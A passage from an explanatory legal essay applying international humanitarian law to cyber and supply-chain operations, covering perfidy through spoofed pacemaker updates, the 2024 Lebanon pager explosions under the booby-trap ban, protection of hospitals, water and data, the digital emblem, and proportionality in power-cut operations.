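The best-known of these invented cases also concerns a commander, whose enemies know that he has a pacemaker and write malware to disrupt its rhythm. The malware carries false credentials that identify it as coming from a legitimate medical source. His own side's computer network accepts them, the malware reaches the pacemaker, and he has a heart attack.

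The target is a combatant, so killing him is not unlawful in itself, and the objection is to the disguise. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that IHL protects someone and then betraying that trust. The standard example is a soldier who raises a white flag and shoots the enemy who comes to accept his surrender. Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful because they do not exploit the enemy's respect for IHL.

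A violation has four elements:

- an act that invites the adversary's confidence;
- an intention to betray that confidence;
- a protection under international law to which the confidence relates;
- the adversary's death or injury.

The Protocol adds capture to the last element, but most of the Tallinn experts thought that customary law does not. The experts disagreed about whether a failed attempt counts, but agreed that the deception must be the proximate cause of the harm, though the harm may come days later. The person deceived need not be the one who dies, as when an officer believes a false offer of surrender and sends other soldiers into an ambush.

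Posing as a civilian or a doctor in order to kill is perfidy, but hiding who launched an operation is not, any more than it is for a sniper to stay out of sight. In the pacemaker case, the attackers use false credentials to pass as a medical source, but no human sees the credentials. Most of the experts thought it was enough that the attackers had betrayed the confidence of the adversary's computer system. The others replied that confidence requires a human. The same split appears in the 2017 edition.

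If the majority is right, the legality of killing the commander depends on how the code gets in, even though the resulting heart attack is the same. It may be lawful to use an unprotected connection without impersonating anyone, but it is unlawful to gain access by posing as the manufacturer or a clinic.

#### The case for requiring a human

Price sides with the minority, mainly because of the wording. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something about legal protection, and a computer has no beliefs. It installs any incoming file that meets certain conditions. The American law on military commissions and the Elements of Crimes of the International Criminal Court are more explicit, since both require the perpetrator to have invited the confidence or belief "of one or more persons".

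Price also argues that States should not extend the rule to machines. Private companies own more than 90% of cyberspace's networks and infrastructure, so malware that blends into its surroundings nearly always looks civilian. Lawful camouflage would be very hard to distinguish from a false claim to civilian status, and he expects States to ignore a rule that took away most of their cyber capabilities. An army may already use the enemy's passwords, because each side is responsible for guarding its own. He thinks the same reasoning should apply to the checks a computer makes before accepting a file.

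As Price acknowledges, the best reply is that his reading distinguishes between operations that are the same in every way that matters to the victim. Suppose one pacemaker installs updates automatically, another requires its owner to approve them on his phone, and false updates kill both owners. On Price's view, only the second killing is perfidious, because only the second man was deceived. If the malware first turned off the second pacemaker's approval requirement, that killing would not be perfidious either, so the attackers would escape the rule by taking away the victim's chance to notice the fraud.

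Price answers that perfidy is an offence of deception, not of killing. A commander is a lawful target, and deceiving his pacemaker does not make anyone less willing to believe a white flag. This is a good answer for white flags, but the rule also protects people outside the fighting, including medical suppliers. If armies may kill through false medical updates, patients and doctors have a reason to refuse real ones. Turning on automatic updates is also a human decision to trust anything that carries the manufacturer's credentials, even though the cardiologist makes it before the false update exists.

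The wording therefore favours Price, but the majority can make a reasonable case from the rule's purpose. An adviser to the attackers should warn them that most of the Tallinn experts would call the operation unlawful, and that they can avoid the dispute by not impersonating anyone with medical or civilian status. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would have more trouble reaching that conclusion than those experts did, because the Elements of Crimes refer to "persons". The dispute will arise again when the deceived system is an AI agent.

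### The exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, had issued them to its members while it was fighting Israel. Hezbollah's walkie-talkies began to explode the next day. Some of the facts are still in dispute.

#### What was rigged

Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the operation on American television three months later. They said it had started ten years earlier with walkie-talkies that contained hidden explosives (Superville, 2024, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*). One agent, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, said the explosive device was inside the radio's battery. In 2022 Mossad learned that Hezbollah was buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. It used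 shell companies, including one in Hungary, to partner with Gold Apollo, which did not know Mossad was involved, and sold Hezbollah a slightly larger model with room for explosives.

The agents said that Mossad tested the pagers on dummies to find a charge that would hurt only the person holding one. It also tested ring tones until it found one that sounded urgent enough to make people take the pager out of their pocket. By September 2024 Hezbollah had about 5,000 of the pagers.

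Gallant, Israel's defence minister at the time, gave an account of the timing of the pager attack that the military censor released only in September 2026. Israel learned in early August 2024 that a Hezbollah operative suspected the pagers, and killed him. Testing equipment then arrived in Lebanon. Gallant said the choice was to activate the devices or soon see them exposed, according to Cregor's *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (2026). A spokesman for Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed in November 2024 that the prime minister had approved the operation, according to DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024), although Cregor's article says Israel has never publicly acknowledged it.

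According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Lebanese health ministry's count for the first day was at least 12 dead, including two children and two health workers, and at least 2,800 injured. By November, Lebanese officials had counted 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded over both days. Cregor cites a later estimate of at least 59 dead and about 4,500 injured. UN human rights experts said in a statement from OHCHR (2024), the UN's human rights office, that about 500 people suffered severe eye injuries. None of these totals separates fighters from civilians.

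#### The treaty on booby-traps

Israel and Lebanon are both parties to Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1996 text that restricts mines, booby-traps and "other devices" in wars between States and in conflicts with armed groups. Israel has declared that it accepts the Protocol's application to conflicts with armed groups only when they take place on the territory of a party. Roorda (2024), in *Is it Cake?*, considers the declaration legally ineffective and adds that the condition was met anyway, since the fighting took place in Israel and Lebanon.

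The Protocol defines a booby-trap as a device or material "designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure" that goes off unexpectedly when someone touches or approaches a harmless-looking object or does something that seems safe. "Other devices" are "manually emplaced" munitions, including improvised bombs, that someone sets off by hand or remote control, or that go off after a delay. Article 7(2) bans both types if they take the form of apparently harmless portable objects "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". The ban makes no exception for attacks on fighters, so if it covers the pagers, using them was unlawful even against Hezbollah's most senior commander.

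Lawyers disagree about almost every phrase of this definition. The day after the first explosions, William Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, provisionally concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024) that the pagers were booby-traps and that Article 7(2) prohibited them. He relied on early reports that a message armed the pagers and that the next use set them off. The retired agents later said that the pagers would explode even if nobody pressed a button. A pager that explodes by remote command while nobody is using it fits the definition of "other devices" better, unless carrying it counts as the apparently safe act.

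Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* (2024) that the Protocol may have a gap, because the words "manually emplaced" may not cover pagers that a shipping service probably delivered. But they also report that the drafters chose the phrase to distinguish devices that a person puts in place from those dropped from the air. Pagers passed from hand to hand seem closer to the first group, even though Hezbollah's own people distributed them.

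The longest argument has been about "designed and constructed". Sari (2024), in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps*, reads the phrase as covering only objects made as bombs from the outset. The Protocol's definition of a booby-trap includes adapted devices, but Article 7(2) omits "adapted". The working group that drafted the rule in 1979 and 1980 referred to "prefabricated" booby-traps suitable for mass production. The same reading appears in the British and American military manuals, which describe the ban as a way to stop armies from scattering large numbers of dangerous objects that children might pick up.

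Roorda finds it close to absurd to ban bombs made to look like pagers but allow working pagers that contain explosives. A working pager is more likely to reach a civilian, who might borrow or buy it. He accepts that soldiers may improvise in the field, but sees little resemblance between that and preparing thousands of devices far from the front. The UN experts also said the ban could cover a modified civilian pager.

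Sari and Roorda both wrote before the agents spoke to CBS News, and Roorda assumed that Israel had intercepted finished pagers and altered them. But Cohen and Shany, relying on press reports, say that the Hungarian company obtained a licence and produced specially designed pagers with explosive in their batteries, and CBS News introduced its interview as the story of how the agents "built the devices". Sari accepts that a device can be prefabricated even if its maker uses existing circuit boards or batteries, so if these accounts are accurate, the pagers probably fall under the ban on his reading too. The radios are harder to classify, since Mossad may have put a purpose-built explosive battery into an otherwise ordinary radio.

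Cohen and Shany also argue that military equipment is not "harmless". They point to an early draft of the rule, proposed by four countries including France and Britain, that expressly excluded military equipment and supplies. The final text has no such exclusion, but this could equally mean that the negotiators rejected it. They also say that a broad reading of Article 7(2) would make Article 7(1) largely redundant, because Article 7(1) prohibits attaching booby-traps to particular things, such as toys and medical equipment. Sari draws a distinction that answers this point, although he uses it for a different purpose. He reads Article 7(1) as covering traps attached to some other object, and Article 7(2) as covering objects that are themselves traps.

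The argument that the pagers were prohibited weapons is stronger on the facts now public than it was in September 2024. The main remaining doubt concerns the devices that exploded without any act by their holders.

#### Who was holding them

An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon is lawful. In *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security*, a speech to the UN Security Council, UN human rights chief Volker Türk said that the attackers did not know who had each device, where it was or who was nearby. He found it difficult to see how such an attack could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions. Amnesty International called the attacks indiscriminate and wanted them investigated as war crimes.

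Cohen and Shany defend the operation on the assumption that nearly all the pagers went to military operatives. Hezbollah had some 30,000 fighters and bought only 5,000 of these pagers, for confidential communication, so it presumably gave them to people with operational roles. The pagers would then be military objectives. Cohen and Shany compare the risk to civilians with the error rate of missiles. They argue that an army may fire a barrage at a military target even if 5 to 10% of the missiles will miss and some civilians will almost certainly be hurt.

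The comparison is not exact, because someone who fires a missile chooses where it should land and can look at what is there, while nobody chose the grocery shops where some of the pagers exploded. Cohen and Shany concede that some pagers probably went to medical staff and that the Iranian ambassador apparently had one. Boothby points out that members of Hezbollah with purely political, diplomatic or administrative jobs are civilians. Mossad's tests on dummies support the claim that it tried to spare bystanders, but they are not evidence of who held the pagers.

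Cohen and Shany also argued that the trigger protected civilians, because a relative who picked up a beeping pager had no reason to open the message. That argument fails if the agents were right that the pagers would explode even if nobody opened the message. Israel's intelligence on how Hezbollah distributed the pagers would be the most useful evidence, but it remains secret. Fear of exposure can explain why Israel acted on 17 September, but Israel had at least five weeks after the first warning, and years before that, to find out who was getting the pagers.

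One of the agents said that the goal was less to kill fighters than to send a message, and that people "without hands and eyes" would be walking proof of Israeli superiority. Wounding fighters is not unlawful in itself, and Boothby saw nothing unusual in a weapon that injures by blast and fragments. But violence intended to spread terror among civilians is a war crime, as the UN experts noted. When asked whether people in Lebanon were meant to fear that their air conditioners might explode, the other agent said "we want them to feel vulnerable". A court would have to decide whether "them" meant Hezbollah or the Lebanese public.

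#### Why this was not a purely cyber operation

The pagers killed people with explosives that Mossad had placed in them through deception in the supply chain, without breaking into a network. A coded message set off the explosives, and many people described the event as a cyberattack, but the same message would only have made an ordinary pager beep. An explosion that maims people is an attack under Article 49 however it is triggered, so the operation does little to clarify when code counts as violence.

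The difference also determines whether Article 7(2) can apply. If someone found a way to overheat the normal battery of an unmodified device using only software, people might be burned or killed, but the ban would not cover the device because it would contain no explosive material. An adviser would then have to ask whether the code itself was a booby-trap.

### Whether code alone can be a booby-trap

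Rule 106 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 prohibits cyber booby-traps associated with objects that IHL specifies, as did the 2013 edition. The treaty definition of a booby-trap refers to a "device or material", which on one view means something tangible. Schmitt and the other experts in 2013 looked instead at function, and saw no legal reason to distinguish a physical trap from code that has the same effect.

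The conditions attached to cyber booby-traps exclude most malware. Whoever sets the trap must intend it to work unexpectedly and to kill or injure people, so code that harms only machines does not qualify. The act that triggers it must look safe to a reasonable person. The trap must also be associated in some way with a listed object, such as medical equipment, food or drink, or things made for children.

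The experts give the example of an email to an employee of a water plant that serves both soldiers and civilians. The email appears to come from his doctor. When he opens the attachment, malware stops the purification process, and the soldiers who drink the water fall ill, as the senders intended. The experts considered this an unlawful booby-trap even if the harm to civilians would not be disproportionate. The only link to medicine is the supposed sender, so a State could reasonably object that a message about health is not a medical object.

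Code in a pacemaker could stay dormant until a doctor connects equipment for a routine check, and then stop the patient's heart. This would meet the experts' conditions more easily than their own example does, because the doctor's act looks safe, the code is meant to kill, and the pacemaker is medical equipment. Rule 106 would forbid the operation even if the patient were an enemy general, and no one would need to decide whether a computer can have confidence. The rule would not apply if an operator sent the fatal command himself, because no safe-looking act would trigger the code.

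The code in the hospital laboratory was probably not a booby-trap, because it was designed to lock a system rather than to kill anyone, even if the operators could foresee a death. It would have been a booby-trap if State A had written it to change a patient's recorded blood group whenever a technician opened the patient's file, so that the next transfusion would kill the patient.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

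Lawyers should be able to find many of these problems before an operation begins. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The 2013 Tallinn Manual applies this requirement to code that can injure people or damage objects, and to associated systems.

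This duty varies between States. Israel and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, and the Tallinn experts could not agree that Article 36 is customary law. But they agreed that every State must ensure its cyber weapons comply with IHL, and most thought a legal adviser's advice to the relevant commander could be enough. Boothby goes further and thinks all States must review new weapons before using them.

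Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse. For code that stops pacemakers, they would have to ask:

- whether it causes suffering that has no military purpose;
- whether operators can direct it at one device and keep it from spreading to others;
- whether a specific rule, such as the one on booby-traps, forbids it.

Reviewers would need a technical description, test results and details of how the code distinguishes its target from other devices. A significant change to the code requires a new review, but routine debugging does not. Meeting these requirements could be difficult, because a manufacturer's update might change how a pacemaker responds and make earlier tests outdated.

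A weapons review may also fail to cover the attacker's disguise. The code that stops the heart is a means of warfare, while posing as a medical supplier to enter the device is a method. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers both, but the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether States outside the Protocol must check their methods in the same way. Such a State could approve the code and leave the question of perfidy to whoever plans the operation.

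A weapon can pass legal review and still be used unlawfully. Lawyers reviewing the Lebanese pagers could have decided whether Article 7(2) allowed them, but could not have established who would be holding them on 17 September. Israel had years to carry out such a review. States need not disclose their reviews, so outsiders may never learn whether Israel's lawyers considered the booby-trap ban before Mossad sold Hezbollah the first pager.

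## Checking whether the target had legal protection

Whether a person with a pacemaker is a lawful target depends on that person's role in the war. When operators disable a database, a waterworks or a power station, a legal adviser has to ask what the object does and who relies on it. Some objects, including hospitals and water supplies, have special protection that can make an operation unlawful even if it does not qualify as an attack.

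### Military objectives, civilian objects and dual use

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Every other object is civilian, and nobody may attack it. A railway's signalling system might therefore be a military objective while the line carries tanks to the front and a civilian object again once it no longer does. If it is doubtful whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

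"Dual use" describes an object that serves both soldiers and civilians, but it is not a separate legal category. On the traditional view, an object that meets both conditions is a military objective even if most of its users are civilians. This could expose much of the internet to attack, because armies send messages through civilian cables, routers and satellites. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, three ICRC lawyers, argue that the law is stricter and requires an attacker to assess each separable part of a network, so military traffic on one server does not make the whole network a target. Networks also reroute traffic automatically. If the army's messages would take another path, disabling a router brings no definite advantage, and the router remains a civilian object.

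The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 29* applies the test to a water treatment plant that supplies both a capital city and nearby army camps. State B's operators open the chlorine valves while the sensors show normal values, and the water poisons thousands of people and kills several, including two soldiers. *Scenario 29* accepts that the plant was a military objective because it supplied the camps, but still finds the operation unlawful, partly because poisoned tap water cannot be confined to soldiers.

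State B later disables a sewage plant upstream of a river from which the soldiers now drink. According to the analysis, this plant was probably not a military objective, because it only kept the river clean and did not deliver water to the army. The distinction is fine, since the soldiers depended on both plants, but it shows that an army's reliance on a civilian service does not automatically make that service a lawful target.

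### Medical units, their computers and their data

Parties to an armed conflict must "respect and protect" medical units, which include hospitals, blood transfusion centres and their stores. The ICRC's *Protection of Medical Personnel, Units and Transports During Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that the duty to respect a hospital prohibits any undue interference with its work, as well as attacks on it. This applies whether the interference kills someone or only slows the hospital down. The ICRC's examples of interference include disabling a hospital's computers and deleting, altering or encrypting its patients' data.

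In the hospital laboratory case, State A broke IHL by deliberately disabling a hospital's laboratory, even if its planners had good evidence of a tested backup and Israel would therefore not call the lockout an attack. An adviser should therefore check for special protection before spending much time on Article 49. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal adviser and a technical adviser at the ICRC, call the disputes over lost functionality and data "largely inconsequential" for medical data.

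The Tallinn experts also treated the duty as wider than the ban on attacks. They thought it would forbid altering positioning data to send a medical helicopter the wrong way, even though this would not be an attack. The medical data they had in mind includes patients' records, the data equipment needs to work properly and the data hospitals use to track supplies.

It is less clear how far the duty covers spying. Gisel and colleagues, who are ICRC lawyers, discuss operators who search a hospital's records for an enemy commander's next appointment, so that soldiers can capture or kill him on the way. Although the operators delete nothing and every machine keeps working, the lawyers think the search could violate the duty, because it could impede the hospital's medical work and make it harder for doctors to keep patients' confidence. The Tallinn experts would allow harmless reconnaissance to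 find out whether somebody is misusing a hospital for military purposes.

According to the ICRC, the duty to protect requires a party that learns of a serious cyber threat to a medical facility to take feasible steps against it if it has the power to do so. State B would therefore have to act on a warning that intruders were in the laboratory's network. State A could not lawfully ignore a group of hackers associated with the conflict that was locking hospitals out of their systems if it was able to stop them.

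#### Which health services qualify

Under the rule described in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Protection of medical units during armed conflict*, a civilian hospital has special protection only if it belongs to a party to the conflict or is recognised and authorised by the competent authority of one of the parties. A public hospital in State B would normally qualify. An unauthorised private clinic is still a civilian object, so the enemy may not attack it, but the wider ban on interference does not cover it. The dispute over whether a lockout is an attack therefore matters again for that clinic.

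A hospital can also lose its special protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. Launching cyber operations from the hospital's computers could be such an act, but treating wounded soldiers is not. Even when a hospital is misused, the enemy must give a warning before attacking and, where appropriate, allow a reasonable time to comply. The warning may expose operators who have been secretly watching the hospital's network.

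Losing special protection does not automatically make the hospital a military objective. Jourdan argues that some harmful acts contribute too indirectly or speculatively to military action to satisfy Article 52. For example, if an army once routed a few messages through the hospital's server, disabling the server a month later might bring no military advantage. The attacker would also have to follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

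The duty to respect medical services applies most clearly when operators deliberately interfere with them. If a hospital loses power because it shares a line with a military headquarters, the adviser also has to weigh the expected civilian harm under the proportionality rule.

### Drinking water and other necessities

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I protects objects that civilians cannot survive without, such as food, crops, livestock, drinking-water installations and irrigation works. A party may not attack, destroy, remove or "render useless" these objects. The words "render useless" extend the rule beyond attacks, so operators who delete the settings that a plant needs to purify water may violate the rule without physically damaging the plant. This does not depend on whether the settings themselves count as an object.

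Other systems may qualify because these necessities depend on them. The Tallinn experts did not think the internet as a whole was indispensable to survival, but accepted that the computer systems that run electrical generators or waterworks could be, depending on the circumstances.

The treaty rule applies only if the party acts in order to deny the object's value as sustenance to civilians or to the enemy, whatever its motive. Operators who stop a city's pumps to drive people out meet this condition. It is less certain that operators meet it if they cut power to a radar station knowing that the pumps will stop too. Gisel and colleagues read the rule as also covering operations that "can be expected" to make the water supply useless. That reading protects civilians better, but State A could reply that it leaves the words about purpose with little effect. The expected harm from the loss of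 water would still count under the rule of proportionality.

Two exceptions cover supplies that only the enemy's forces use and objects that directly support military action. A party may not rely on the second if its operation is likely to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move. State B cannot rely on either exception in the chlorine scenario, because the plant supplied most of the capital's people. The camps' use of the plant made it a military objective under Article 52 but did not remove its special protection.

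### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release water or radioactive material and cause severe losses among civilians. The same ban covers other military objectives at or near these sites. Cyber operators therefore may not disable a military computer at a nuclear station if this could stop the reactor's cooling and release radiation. Military gain cannot justify such an attack, except in a few narrowly defined cases.

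Those exceptions apply only if the installation gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A dam or dyke must also be used for something other than its normal function, while a nuclear station must give that support by supplying electricity. Cyber operations may make the exception harder to use. If a cyber operation can safely disconnect a nuclear station from the grid, the attacker will struggle to show that an attack risking a radiation leak was the only way to cut off the army's electricity.

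Unlike the rules on hospitals and water, Article 56 applies only to attacks. This makes little practical difference, because an operation that planners expect to flood a valley or cause a reactor meltdown is an attack under every published definition. The omission of chemical plants from the article's list of protected installations matters more. In a war, the Saudi petrochemical plant where intruders installed Triton would have had only the general protection of a civilian object, however poisonous its gases. The treaty also does not bind the United States. On customary law, Tallinn Manual 2.0 says only that attackers must take "particular care" to avoid releasing floodwater or radiation and causing severe civilian losses.

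### Whether data is an object

Birth registers, bank accounts and tax records lack the special protection that medical records have. Whether an enemy may delete them can depend on whether data is an "object". If data is an object, deleting a civilian database destroys a civilian object and is an unlawful attack. If data is not an object, the deletion is an attack only when planners should expect it to cause further harm, such as death, injury or damage to equipment. On the expansive reading, disabling a system also counts as such harm.

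Biggio and Kastelic found only 11 States that have addressed whether data is an object. Seven treat it as one, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Israel and Denmark say it is not, and the other two say the issue needs more study. The seven are a clear majority of the nine that took a position, but all 11 together make up less than 6% of the UN's members, which is thin evidence of a customary rule.

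The case against treating data as an "object" relies on the ordinary meaning of the word. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes an object as something visible and tangible, and most of the Tallinn experts concluded that data is neither. A broader meaning could also go too far, because deleting even a trivial civilian file might then count as an attack. Data still has some protection under the narrow reading. Israel and Denmark both accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things.

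Gisel and colleagues reply that the 1987 passage distinguished objects from aims or purposes, not from intangible goods. This weakens the main authority for the narrow reading, though it does not show that the drafters meant to include data. Supporters of the broad reading also point out that IHL already treats places and animals as objects, but this is less persuasive because people can see and touch both.

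Their best argument is about the purpose of the rules. An army that burned a town's paper land register would destroy a civilian object, and it is hard to see why the register should lose protection once the town has digitized it. Deleting data can also stop public services and businesses more completely than wrecking a building. France justifies its protection of civilian, bank and medical data by "the current state of digital dependence". CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that the ICRC again urged States at the UN in July 2026 to pay attention to civilian data.

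Whether data counts as an object also matters for military data. Biggio and Kastelic imagine a data centre that runs an army's weapon simulations. If data is an object, the simulation software can be a military objective in its own right, rather than only the building and its machines. An attacker might then have to delete the software instead of burning the building if both would bring a similar advantage, because the Protocol requires the option expected to endanger civilians least.

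The cases below show when the dispute matters. In each, State A's operators alter blood-group records during a war with State B.

| Records altered | If data is not an object | If data is an object | Special medical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live records that hospital staff use for transfusions | An attack, because planners should expect deaths | An attack | Violated |
| The hospital's archive of patients who died long ago | Not an attack if nobody relies on it | An attack on a civilian object | Probably violated, though State A could say that it did not interfere with care |
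| Customer files of a company selling diet plans by blood group | Not an attack if no harm is expected | An attack on a civilian object | Does not apply |

Denmark and Germany would agree that altering the live records was unlawful, although they disagree about whether data counts as a civilian object. The diet company's case would depend on which view applies. Its files resemble the birth records in a Cyber Law Toolkit scenario that ComplexDiscovery describes, where hackers erase a nation's register and its backups. The scenario treats the erasure as a prohibited attack on a civilian object. Israel and Denmark would accept that conclusion only if harm beyond the lost data was foreseeable.

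Military medical units have the same special protection as civilian hospitals, so State A could not avoid the rules by choosing a military hospital. Changing the recorded blood groups of wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, so that a transfusion kills them, would be as unlawful as doing it to civilians.

### Makers of medical devices

A factory that makes implants is probably not a medical unit, even though it is part of the healthcare system in the everyday sense. The ICRC's definition covers establishments organised to search for, collect, transport, diagnose or treat the wounded and sick, or to prevent disease. It includes only the medical and pharmaceutical stores "of such units". The definition therefore covers a hospital's store of hip implants but normally not the manufacturer's warehouse.

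On this reading, Stryker was a civilian company and not a medical unit when hackers wiped its systems. *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) mentions the company's $450 million contract with the US Defense Department, but that contract would not by itself make Stryker a military objective. What a company sells to an army matters more than the value of the contract. Missile parts contribute to military action, but it would make little sense to say the same of surgical equipment, since IHL protects the army surgeons who use it.

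An operation against a manufacturer can still violate the protection of hospitals. The ICRC's 1987 commentary lists blocking supplies as an example of interfering with medical work. If operators disable a manufacturer's ordering system to leave surgeons without implants, the hospitals are the real target, and the adviser has a good case that the operation fails to respect them. The case is weaker if the operators wanted to hurt the company and the hospitals merely had to wait for implants.

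The connection is closer when hospital equipment relies on the manufacturer's server every day. The Tallinn Manual treats data that a medical device needs to work properly as medical data. Altering that data to disable a hospital's scanners would interfere with the hospital, wherever the server is. The manufacturer's other computers would remain ordinary civilian objects.

### The digital emblem

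A pilot who sees a red cross on a hospital roof can tell that the building has special protection, but an operator looking at a network address may see no comparable sign. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem to mark the digital assets of authorised military and civilian medical services, of the ICRC and of other parts of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* describes it as a cryptographic signature that certifies whose infrastructure an intruder has reached. It would not block the intruder.

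The ICRC settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. D'Cunha and Vignati explain that no central body would issue the emblems, because the competent authorities on each side already decide who may display the physical emblem. An operator must be able to check for the emblem without alerting the network's owner, because armed forces would have a reason not to look if the check could expose their operation. A hospital must be able to switch the emblem off if displaying it becomes dangerous.

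Linker's *The Digital Emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace* says ETH Zurich's prototype of the digital emblem was first tested in a military exercise in 2025. The exercise was Crossed Swords, which the CCDCOE runs. Two standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the UN's International Telecommunication Union, began work on the emblem that year. The ICRC launched a second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* says the work now is to test how people can deploy, find, authenticate and verify the emblem in real conditions. Swissinfo expects this to take several years.

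States will also have to write the emblem into IHL. They could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already covers the flashing blue light on medical aircraft and has a simplified amendment procedure, or negotiate a fourth additional protocol, which would take longer. Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, is somewhat hopeful because the change would be technical and would leave the scope of existing protection largely unchanged. States have also overcome difficult politics before to adopt an additional emblem, the red crystal. Once the new emblem is adopted, the existing rules against misuse would apply in full, for example if an army marked its own servers as a hospital's.

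How many attackers would respect the emblem is uncertain, and some might use it to find hospitals. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that people could have had the same fear about marked ambulances in 1864, but visibility turned out to protect them. That history is encouraging, although a criminal gang looking for a victim that will pay quickly has different motives from an army. The emblem could be most useful for preventing mistakes. Operators could program their code to stop when it detects the emblem, and those who ignored it would find it harder to claim they had not known the network was a hospital's. A hospital without the emblem would keep its legal protection.

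Many health organisations could not use the digital emblem. Liivoja points out that it would only show protection that already exists, so the strict rules on the physical emblem would apply to it too, and these exclude some medical facilities and many humanitarian organisations. He sees a dilemma for the project's supporters, who could lose backing if they are open about these limits and cause disappointment later if they are not. An unauthorised clinic could not display the emblem, and a device manufacturer probably could not either. Synnovis, whose laboratories serve hospitals in London, would have a better claim because it helps to diagnose patients, but in a war it would still need government recognition and authorisation.

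## Weighing expected civilian deaths when a service is cut

Military sites often draw their electricity from the same grid as homes and hospitals. Even if a site is a lawful target, anyone who attacks its power supply must satisfy the rule of proportionality and take precautions. The duty to take precautions can require a plan that is safer for civilians, even when the original plan is proportionate.

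### What goes into the calculation

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if planners may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts, emphasises that commanders base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and other States declared this when they ratified the Protocol.

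The words "concrete and direct" limit which advantages count. Schmitt (2019), in *Wired Warfare 3.0*, cites the ICRC's commentary, under which the advantage must be substantial and relatively close. Blinding a radar while aircraft fly past it qualifies, but damaging civilian morale to change the enemy's position in peace talks does not.

Under Article 51, planners must count indirect civilian harm that they can foresee, such as the deaths of patients when a power cut stops a hospital's equipment. According to Schmitt, the temporary loss of a civilian service matters only if it puts people at risk of physical harm or objects at risk of damage. On this view, planners must count one ventilator patient endangered by a power cut, but not 100,000 households that only spend an evening in the dark.

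CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* does not treat economic loss as damage in its own right, but does use it to decide how much weight a damaged object deserves. A burnt-out transformer therefore counts for more if the local economy depends on it.

### A two-hour power cut and 500 ventilators

Suppose State A plans to cut the power to a radar station in State B for two hours while its aircraft fly past. The same line supplies 500 people who use ventilators at home, each with a battery that lasts six hours. If the power returns on schedule, nobody should die. State A's engineers estimate a 10% chance that the outage will outlast the batteries, and its doctors estimate that 20% of the patients would then die.

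An overrun would therefore kill 100 people, which is 20% of 500. At a 10% chance of an overrun, the expected toll is 10 deaths. The engineers then develop a way to restore the power remotely and test it on a copy of the grid's control system. This lowers the chance of an overrun to 2% and the expected toll to two deaths.

| Plan | Chance of an overrun | Deaths if it overruns | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
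| Without the tested method | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| With the tested method | 2% | 100 | 2 |

The average is the number of deaths per operation if State A repeated the same operation many times. On a single night, the operation would likely kill either no one or about 100 people. It would almost never kill 10, because all the patients depend on the same line, so one failure endangers all of them.

In another operation, each of the 500 patients might face a separate 2% risk of dying. The average would again be 10 deaths, but the total would usually be between five and 15, and 100 deaths would be practically impossible. A commander told only that "10 deaths are expected" cannot tell the two operations apart, but might well accept one and refuse the other if they knew the difference. The adviser should therefore report the chance of an overrun and the number of deaths it would cause, along with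 the average.

CCDCOE's analysis suggests that civilian deaths can be "expected" even when the most likely result is no deaths. In its scenario, the planners see only a "moderate likelihood" that their malware will spread to civilian computers, but the analysis still counts the damage it would do there, without discounting it for the chance that the malware does not spread. If deaths counted only when they were the most likely result, State A could ignore a one-in-ten chance of killing 100 people every time it cut the power.

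The result also depends on assumptions that planners may find hard to check. If 5% of the batteries were worn out, 25 patients could lose their ventilators within the planned two hours. A 20% death rate among those patients would mean five deaths even if the power came back on time, and the tested method would not prevent them.

### Why there is no exchange rate

IHL does not specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a radar station. Gisel quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor. The committee said the proportionality test compares "unlike quantities and values". An Israeli military manual likewise says there is no set formula and the question is one of degree.

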